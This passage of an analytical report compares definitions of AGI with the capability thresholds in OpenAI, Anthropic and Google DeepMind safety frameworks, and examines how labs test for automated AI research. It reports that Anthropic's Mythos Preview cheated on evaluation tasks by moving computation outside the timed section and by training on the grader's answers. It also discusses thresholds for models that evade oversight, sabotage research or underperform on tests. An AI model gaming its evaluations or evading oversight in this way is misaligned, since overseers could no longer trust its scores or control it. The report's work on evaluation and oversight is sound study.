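Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI. They say that a system below the median on any faculty will probably struggle in some real situations, and that a system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability. The framework's main weakness is that much of it lacks suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many good tests are public, so models may have seen the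 answers in training. For specialised skills, their comparison group also sets a much lower standard than the skilled adults used in the levels scale, as the programming example shows.

### Judging GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition, test or standard of evidence, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

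The evidence on the best models of late 2026 is mixed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the analyst djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Many skilled mathematicians never resolve one. But in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

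The 86 percent comes from an exam that Kelly and colleagues built from questions some model had already got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. People also get easy questions wrong. These findings describe the leading models as a group, so the verdicts below are about a model of Astra's class and use Astra's own results where they exist.

Astra has not been shown to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Solving open math problems shows that AI can outperform people at some valuable work, but mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy, and nobody has compared Astra with workers across most of it. Astra's inconsistency also weakens the claim that it is "highly autonomous", since a system that needs checking on easy tasks is not working independently. The definition is harder to meet if physical work counts.

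On the levels scale of Morris and colleagues, Astra plausibly reaches Level 2, the median skilled adult, if "most cognitive tasks" means a simple majority. But under their rule for disproof, a system falls short of a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Easy questions about pictures might be such tasks. Whether they rule out Level 2 depends on whether getting them right most of the time is adequate, and on how many such failures are allowed, since the scale sets no pass mark. Level 4 requires the 99th percentile over a wide range of tasks. The leading models surely reach it in parts of mathematics, but nobody has shown that they reach it across the whole range.

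A model of this class would probably not count as AGI-level on Hendrycks and colleagues' score, which requires all 100 points. It would have to make up the 6 points that GPT-5 lost on visual processing, the area in which Kelly and colleagues found most of the errors. It would also have to store new memories reliably, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. A model with full marks on everything else would reach only 90. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

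Nobody can judge whether the model is AGI-level using Burnell and colleagues' profile until the missing tests and human baselines exist. If the visual errors put the model below the median adult on perception, its profile would show a significant weakness, however well it did at reasoning.

**Skill at learning.** The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure this. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a system explores an unfamiliar environment without instructions, works out the goal and plans how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On an earlier version, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent.

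The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because labs often do not disclose how the parts fit together and nobody uses the bare model. They concede that this makes a model look more intelligent whenever somebody builds better software for it. Assessors of dangerous abilities should use the higher score, since an attacker can use better software too.

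| Definition | Verdict on a model of Astra's class | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unproven | Comparisons with workers across most of the economy |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract | None | Nothing, since the payments no longer depend on AGI |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Plausible | A list of tasks and a pass mark |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 4 | Not shown | The same, with top experts as the comparison |
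| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | A full score, including vision and memory |
| Burnell and colleagues | None yet | New tests and a human baseline |
| Chollet | Strong evidence of skill at learning | Agreement on which software to allow |

Aguilera Briones (2026) carried out a similar exercise in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the levels scale, the psychometric definition and Chollet's definition, and was undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other judges might disagree on details. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have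 since superseded the earlier evidence on learning, but the definitions still lead to different conclusions, so better models do not seem to have resolved the disagreement.

### Critics of the term

When Google DeepMind published its safety plan in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, criticized AGI as too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson replied that the plan's approach "can apply to more than one definition of AGI" and that a strict definition was not central to the argument (Nolan 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*).

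Google's reply is convincing for many safeguards. Limiting who can copy a model's weights, for example, makes theft harder whether the model is at Level 2 or Level 4. The reply is much less convincing for dates and tests. The claim that AGI may plausibly arrive by 2030 has no clear meaning until somebody says what would count as AGI, and a lab cannot test how close its models are to a target it has not described. Khlaaf's criticism applies fully to the term "AGI" when it is left undefined and to Brockman's and Huang's statements, but less to the score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which outsiders can at least try to reproduce and dispute.

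In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects when AI crosses it, because powerful technologies change the economy only as people and organisations learn to use them, which takes years or decades. On this view, governments and businesses would learn very little from a declaration of AGI. The argument is strong for productivity and jobs but weaker for severe misuse, because a single attacker can use a new hacking ability without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A lab can likewise put a model to work on its own research without waiting for wider adoption.

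Other researchers would drop AGI as a goal altogether. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about whose needs AI should serve. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. Safety assessors need not take a side on whether AGI should be the goal, because as long as labs say they are building it, someone has to ask what would happen if they succeeded. But the advice to be specific would improve most safety plans.

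It also matters who decides whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is not false merely because its author profits from a particular verdict, but that outsiders have reason to doubt whether it is fit to be a public standard. Siegler takes Brockman's talk of an AGI era as marketing. A lab might gain from declaring AGI early to attract customers, or from denying it to avoid new obligations. If a safety framework uses the term at all, it should set the test in advance and have someone outside the company apply it.

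### Why the target has to be broken into parts

AI can become dangerous before it becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack power grids and financial systems, keep themselves running indefinitely, or carry out all of AI research without people. Fully automated AI research needs its own threshold. OpenAI placed Astra at the critical level for cybersecurity in the same month that people were arguing over whether it was AGI. A lab that applied its strongest protections only once people agreed that a model was AGI would not yet have applied them to Astra.

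Conversely, a system could match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test and still be little help to somebody making a weapon, because the tests leave out specialised know-how. A high general score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pose a particular danger.

Assessors should test for general abilities as well as dangerous skills, because general abilities make the dangerous skills more useful. Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system acquires its abilities may matter for safety, and give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A model's memory, planning and ability to notice its own errors also matter, since they determine how long it can work without a person to correct it.

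Labs would do better to keep a general definition, such as Level 4, as a reminder of how far ahead to plan, and to divide the target into two lists for testing. One would list the skills that could do serious harm, such as finding security holes or designing pathogens. The other would list the general abilities that let a model use those skills for longer and with less help.

Reliability belongs on the second list. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the attack 54 percent of the time. If the model improves to 99.5 percent per step, it completes the attack 90 percent of the time, even without learning any new hacking techniques.

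## Turning the definition into thresholds that can be tested

The three labs' safety frameworks set separate thresholds for particular dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and none has a threshold called AGI. Each threshold has its own tests and safeguards.

### Why the thresholds are narrower than AGI

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if its risk meets five criteria:

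1. People can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to repair.

"AGI" is a poor threshold because the path to harm depends on which of its many abilities somebody uses, and there is no agreed test for AGI as a whole. It also gives little guidance to the people who build safeguards, because different abilities need different safeguards. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not slow a runaway research loop inside the lab.

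Under the second criterion, a very severe danger can get less attention partly because it is hard to test. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a list for further research. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, but also the need for classified information to study nuclear weapons development fully.

### Why AI research comes closest

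Automated AI research is the threshold that most closely matches AGI because the work is broad. People who improve AI models choose questions, design experiments, write and debug code, interpret messy results and keep projects going for months. A system that replaced all of them would need most of the general abilities in the previous section's definitions. The match is imperfect because such a system might be poor at understanding speech, and a system that equals the median adult at most cognitive tasks might be unable to replace a single researcher at a frontier lab.

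Anthropic's threshold covers, in principle, any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests its models only on AI research. It thinks this work probably suits AI systems' current strengths and is easier to assess than work in other fields. It also warns that faster AI research could by itself quickly lead to all the other dangers its policy covers.

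Labs can also assess a model's ability to do machine-learning research by observing its use in their own work. When a lab tests whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, it has to consider that an attacker may try harder than its testers did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that this is much less of a concern for machine-learning research, because the company does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into it. Google DeepMind may therefore use evidence about how much its own research has sped up, as well as formal tests.

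A lab's own evidence can arrive late. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had failed to notice a dramatic acceleration until after it happened, according to the Ghosts in the Machine news briefing *Anthropic* (2026).

### The three wordings compared

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company has said it will revise its framework. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026.

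| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces researchers | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at costs within a factor of 5 | Critical level, leading indicator: a superhuman research-scientist agent | Automation level 1: a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| AI speeds up research | AI progress runs at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Critical level, lagging indicator: a new model generation takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration level 1: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
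| Lower level for AI research | None | High level: the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |

Meeting either of Anthropic's conditions is enough to reach its threshold, and meeting either of OpenAI's two indicators is enough to reach its Critical level. Google DeepMind treats acceleration and automation as separate levels and recommends stronger security for automation.

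A lab needs to track both whether AI can replace its staff and how much AI speeds up research, because either can happen without the other. Suppose AI did 95 percent of a research project instantly and people did the other 5 percent at their usual speed. The project would finish 20 times as fast, but the lab could not yet replace its staff. AI could also replace the whole staff without speeding anything up if experiments had to wait for computers.

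The cost limits affect when a lab would declare the replacement threshold crossed. Under Anthropic's wording, AI systems count as replacements for human researchers even if they cost five times as much. If the price of running a model of a given ability halved every year, a lab that waited for equal costs would declare the threshold crossed about 2.3 years after one that used Anthropic's limit, because the price would take that long to fall by a factor of five. Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable" costs, so it would probably declare the threshold crossed later than Anthropic. Its wording also leaves unclear whether "any team" means at least one team or every team.

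A *leading indicator* appears before a threshold is crossed, and a *lagging indicator* appears only afterwards. OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, gives little warning. An agent slightly worse than the best researchers would not be superhuman, but it might transform a lab's work if the lab could run thousands of copies cheaply. OpenAI does not define "superhuman" or name a test for it in the framework. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is a lagging indicator, because a model reaches it only after people have used the model and progress has sped up.

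OpenAI's High level measures how much AI helps researchers, whereas the speed thresholds measure the resulting progress. Giving every researcher an AI assistant might add little progress if the lab is short of computing power. The High level also uses how researchers worked in 2024 as its baseline, which becomes harder to reconstruct as fewer of them work without AI. An assessor could ask some researchers to work without AI for a while, but they may be out of practice.

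### What doubling the pace means

Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when a single year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. Its example starts with a year in which training compute grows 3-fold and better algorithms make each unit of compute 3 times as effective. Together they produce a 9-fold *effective scale-up*. Two such years produce 9 × 9 = 81, so a lab at double the rate achieves an 81-fold scale-up in one year. More generally, if ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by *g* each year, progress at *k* times that pace multiplies it by

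*g<sup>k</sup>*

A lab that reported an 18-fold scale-up rather than a 9-fold one would have increased its pace by only about 32 percent, because 9<sup>1.32</sup> is about 18.

If compute still grows 3-fold a year, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve 27-fold a year, for a total of 81-fold. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the old 3-fold rate, so algorithmic progress has to run at three times its old pace. Researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive, because extra research effort usually brings diminishing returns. In the growth model from the section on why labs assess early, a threefold speed-up requires 3<sup>1/*λ*</sup> times the research effort, where *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 0.5, the lab needs nine times the effort.

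For an 81-fold year to cross the threshold, Anthropic requires it to be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research. It excludes growth in headcount, compute or general productivity, so the year would not count if compute grew 27-fold and algorithms improved only 3-fold. The new pace must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations. If that fastest rate was 12-fold a year, the lab would need a 144-fold year.

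In July 2026 Anthropic said the threshold would also not be crossed if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools kept it at the old pace, even though AI would then be responsible for half of all progress. Anthropic argues that the trend may well continue unchanged in this situation, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reasoning makes sense if the concern is a runaway loop, but it is less convincing if the concern is theft, since a model that doubles a thief's progress is just as useful to the thief when the victim's progress is slowing for other reasons.

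The threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can act before it has the measurements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026, because of its overall pace of progress and what it expected from future models.

### How late OpenAI's lagging indicator is

OpenAI's framework gives the example of a new generation of models, comparable to the step from its o1 model to o3, arriving in 4 weeks. That is one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, which implies about 20 weeks per generation that year. The lab must sustain the faster pace "for several months" before it meets the lagging indicator.

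| Meaning of "several months" | Ordinary progress in that time | New generations, at 4 weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | about 3 |
| 4 months | 20 months | about 4 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6.5 |
| 7.2 months | 36 months | about 8 |

In May 2026 an online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that about three years of effective progress would build up before the indicator triggered. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the normal pace would add up to two and a half years. But a lab would hardly reach that pace overnight. If the pace rose steadily over two months, it would average three times normal and add another six months of progress, for a total of three years. The estimate is therefore reasonable if "several" means six months. If it means three, the total with the same run-up is 21 months.

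In Anthropic's units, an ordinary year of progress is a 9-fold scale-up, so 30 months of progress is a 243-fold one. A lab moving at double the normal pace would make only 12 months of ordinary progress in the same six months, a 9-fold scale-up.

The critique's figure applies only if the lagging indicator is what first triggers a response. OpenAI can also declare the Critical level when it sees a superhuman research agent. Its framework calls for extra safeguards once the company forecasts that a model will reach that level, and for work on safeguards to begin when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. These provisions could trigger a response many months earlier, but they depend on a forecast or on OpenAI recognising a superhuman agent.

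Another objection in the critique is that nobody has defined a "generational improvement" or said how to compare one generation with another. This may be the more serious problem, because companies choose when to give a model a new name, and a lab could seem faster by releasing smaller improvements more often. An assessor would have to fix the size of a generational improvement in advance, for example as a stated gain on a group of tests that are not yet saturated, meaning that scores still have room to show improvement.

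### Thresholds for misalignment

A model that does a lab's research could also sabotage it. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 includes a lower, "tracked" level for this danger, based on two abilities. *Situational awareness* is the ability to discover and use relevant details about where and how the model is running. *Stealth* is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when the company "cannot rule out" that these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from sensitive internal uses such as building security systems or automating machine-learning research.

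Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model could therefore be below the threshold when used for chat but above it when used to write the code that trains its successor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked threshold of this kind, but lists undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests as research areas. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include risk tiers for loss of control.

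### Alert levels and safety margins

A model may cross a threshold between tests, so a lab can set an alert level below the threshold and act when a model reaches that level. The gap between the alert level and the threshold has to be larger than the progress a model can make before the next test.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It may also move an alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. This is sensible after a false alert, but outsiders should expect to see the evidence for that conclusion, because moving the threshold would also suppress a valid alert.

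The tracked levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 instead mark capabilities that could already do significant, though not severe, harm. One covers stealth and situational awareness, and another covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes them as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

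OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A group of OpenAI leaders then weighs all the evidence, can ask for deeper studies and makes a recommendation. The High level for self-improvement is an early warning of the Critical level. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High, the company will need to have made significant progress on the security and safety research required for Critical.

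Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold safety margin in effective compute and required a new test after every fourfold increase. It also required a test every three months, because better prompting, tools and fine-tuning can improve a model after its main training run. In October 2024 the company lengthened this interval to six months' worth of such improvements, explaining that quarterly deadlines had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

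Unlike a test on a fixed date, a test triggered by growth in compute adjusts automatically when progress speeds up. The figures below use Anthropic's example of a 9-fold scale-up in an ordinary year.

| Pace of progress | Time until effective compute grows 4-fold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| Double | 3.8 months | 9-fold |
| Five times | 1.5 months | 243-fold |

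With a margin of six, testing every six months is enough at the ordinary pace. At double that pace, a model could exceed the margin by half before the next test. Testing at every fourfold increase stays within the margin at any pace, but at five times the ordinary pace the lab would have to run a full round of tests about every six and a half weeks.

A margin large enough for testing may still be too small for building safeguards. A sixfold margin lasts just under ten months at the ordinary pace and less than five at double the pace. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would be late in both cases, even if the alert came at the right moment. Covering 18 months would require a 27-fold margin at the ordinary pace and a 729-fold margin at double the pace. An alert set that far below the threshold would go off for models that are far from dangerous, so labs need forecasts as well as margins.

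These calculations also assume that effective compute predicts dangerous abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In the October 2024 version of the policy, it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect each model's abilities.

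### Can anybody specify the thresholds in advance?

Anthropic began moving away from detailed thresholds before its 2026 rewrite. In October 2024 it stopped committing to particular tests in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally emerge in groups that match numbered levels.

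Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went further, because tests could not settle whether models had crossed some thresholds. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

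Anthropic now considers lists of required controls too rigid for future safeguards. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems are safe, but doesn't specify which tests and protections should support that case. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good case, and would prefer third parties to judge. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

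A lab that does not know what future tests will look like has good reason to leave the choice of test open. It can still specify which capability worries it, what standard of proof it requires and who decides, so uncertainty about tests is a weaker reason to leave those open.

GovAI, a research organisation, reports another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that openness about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep. They still worry that other labs will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and point out that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework".

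Requiring less of a lab when its model crosses a threshold encourages honest reporting, but it also reduces protection. A lab could reduce the temptation to hide a crossing without weakening the response by letting an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

Critics can object that a threshold does not bind a lab that rewrites it as its models get close. The history of Anthropic's threshold for AI research gives this objection some support.

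| Date | Anthropic's wording or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it into a lower threshold, full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work, and a higher one, dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | Drops the lower threshold and defines the higher one as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
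| April 2026 | Clarifies that progress itself must double, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold from its policy. Under the old policy, once a model crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. GovAI notes that the new policy has no such commitment for AI research, though the company's regular risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

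The April and July changes also settled ambiguities in ways that made the threshold harder to meet. Researchers' productivity would probably double before the rate of progress did, and a lab in which AI offsets a slowdown might have counted under a looser reading. Anthropic describes the April change as mostly a clarification and says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. Both explanations are plausible, since the original wording was unclear. But all three changes in 2026 made the threshold harder to meet, and random corrections should sometimes make it easier.

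Even so, Anthropic declared the threshold met under the latest wording in November 2026. Ghosts in the Machine reports that the company had told investors eight days earlier that it might rewrite the policy. It could have tried to avoid the declaration that way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said so. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also implies that the thresholds were never fully binding.

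The May 2026 critique of OpenAI proposes a firmer rule, under which a lab would halt when its models' *time horizon* passed two months, as judged by an independent body. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate (50 percent in this proposal), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A fixed number would be harder to reinterpret than "superhuman" or "substantially", but testers would need reliable tasks that take people months. A single measure could also miss a lab that sped up its research by running many models on short tasks.

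A lab with a numerical threshold must still decide how much evidence it needs before declaring that the threshold has been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a lab had set its threshold at double the earlier rate, it could not tell from this estimate alone whether the threshold had been crossed, because the range includes values both below and above double.

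| Rule for declaring a crossing | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The whole range must be at or above 2 | Not crossed |
| The best estimate must be at or above 2 | On the line |
| Any of the range is at or above 2 | Treat as crossed |

The same evidence supports three different decisions depending on the rule, so a lab that publishes the number 2 without a rule for applying it has left most of the decision for later. Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" wording for stealth is closest to the strictest rule, while its acceleration level requires that progress has already sped up.

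Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when making its estimate, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

A lab can therefore make a threshold for AI research much firmer without choosing its tests years ahead. It can publish the baseline period, the measure of progress, the required speed-up and how long it must last, the rule for uncertain results, and which body decides. When it changes the threshold's wording, it can apply the old and new versions to its current models and publish both verdicts. If the verdicts differ, readers can see that the change was more than a clarification.

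## Measuring how close current models are

Once a lab has set a threshold, it has to judge whether its newest model has crossed it. Anthropic published such a judgment on April 7, 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to partners who would use it to defend software. Anthropic concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which requires AI either to replace the company's research staff or to double the pace of progress. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

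Anthropic considered test tasks, a survey of its staff, the trend in its models' benchmark scores, and, above all, the opinion of the officer responsible for its policy. Seven months later, the company declared that the threshold had been met.

### Tests that can only rule out a danger

A *rule-out test* consists of tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do. If a model fails, it lacks a necessary skill, so the lab can rule the danger out for now. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may still lack other necessary skills.

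These tests lose their value as models improve. Suppose a lab initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is past the threshold, and suppose a model past the threshold would pass the test 99 percent of the time.

| Share of models below the threshold that pass | Chance the model is past the threshold if it fails | Chance if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

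In the second row, a pass leaves the lab almost exactly where it started, and nearly every model passes. The test is then *saturated*.

Anthropic's earlier system cards used a set of automated research tasks as rule-out tests. By April 2026, nearly all the tasks were saturated. The last column below gives Anthropic's estimates of how long a skilled person would need to reach certain scores.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
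|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level chip code (best result) | 190×, or 427× with experimental software | 399× | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a language model (average) | 34× | 52× | Above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot (best score) | 20.96 | 30.87 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
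| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| A second internal set of tasks | 0.612 | 0.65 | Pass mark of 0.6, with no time given |

Mythos Preview passed every threshold equivalent to 4 or 8 hours of human work and two of the three equivalent to 40 hours. Anthropic wrote that the model exceeded the top human thresholds on all these tasks, but its table shows that the model fell short of the 40-hour threshold on the compiler task. Anthropic dropped other tasks from the card because their scores no longer distinguished between recent models. None of the results counted towards the decision.

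The longest human equivalent on the list is 40 hours, whereas a research project can take months. The model's score for speeding up training is 13 times the mark, and the scale does not extend far enough to show how much human work that represents. To keep these tasks useful, a lab would have had to add harder ones before models passed the old ones.

A model's failure on a test rules out a danger only if the testers got the model's best performance. Opus 4.6 sped up the chip code 190-fold with the standard software around it, just short of the 8-hour mark. With experimental software, the same model reached a 427-fold speedup, well past the 40-hour mark and better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its conclusions.

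Scores can also be too high. Mythos Preview found two ways to cheat that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training task, it moved the real computation outside the timed section. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, and people checked all the highest-scoring runs by hand. A lab that relies on automatic grading alone could easily overestimate a model.

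### Asking the staff

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents said its weaknesses included managing an ambiguous task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking its own work.

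Replacing an entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than the threshold, which covers the whole research staff. If Mythos Preview could not replace a junior researcher, it could not replace everybody. But only 18 people answered, and one said yes. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all staff who agree would run from about 0.1 to 27 percent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had relied on a similar survey, of 16 staff members, to rate the risk from automated research as "very low" for Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The survey was the main evidence because models had saturated most of the task tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

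METR's most important objection was that the survey offered too few answer options. The lowest option for whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. A respondent who thought the chance was 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent, so sixteen such answers cannot show that a risk is very low.

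The follow-up made the result even less reliable. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can also move the result in only one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

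The question's wording also favoured reassuring answers, because it referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because it had found such judgments unreliable in randomised trials with software developers.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations, which removed one source of bias. It still said that holding them would probably have reduced the number of worrying answers. METR recommends that labs let people give any percentage, survey more people, use neutral wording, and record what access each person had to the model and for how long. These changes would take little effort.

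METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a whole field. Anthropic could not cite public use as evidence for Mythos Preview, because the public had no access to it. Labs also lack this evidence for any model they keep for internal use.

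### The slope ratio

As another rule-out test, Anthropic checked whether its models were improving faster than before. If capabilities in general are not accelerating, AI is probably not accelerating them. AI could still be speeding up a lab whose progress would otherwise have slowed, but Anthropic excluded that case from its threshold in July 2026.

No single benchmark can show the trend over several years. Models saturate the old ones, and the new ones are too hard for old models. *Item response theory*, a statistical method developed for comparing people who took different exams, places every model and benchmark on one scale. In a common form of it, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

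1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

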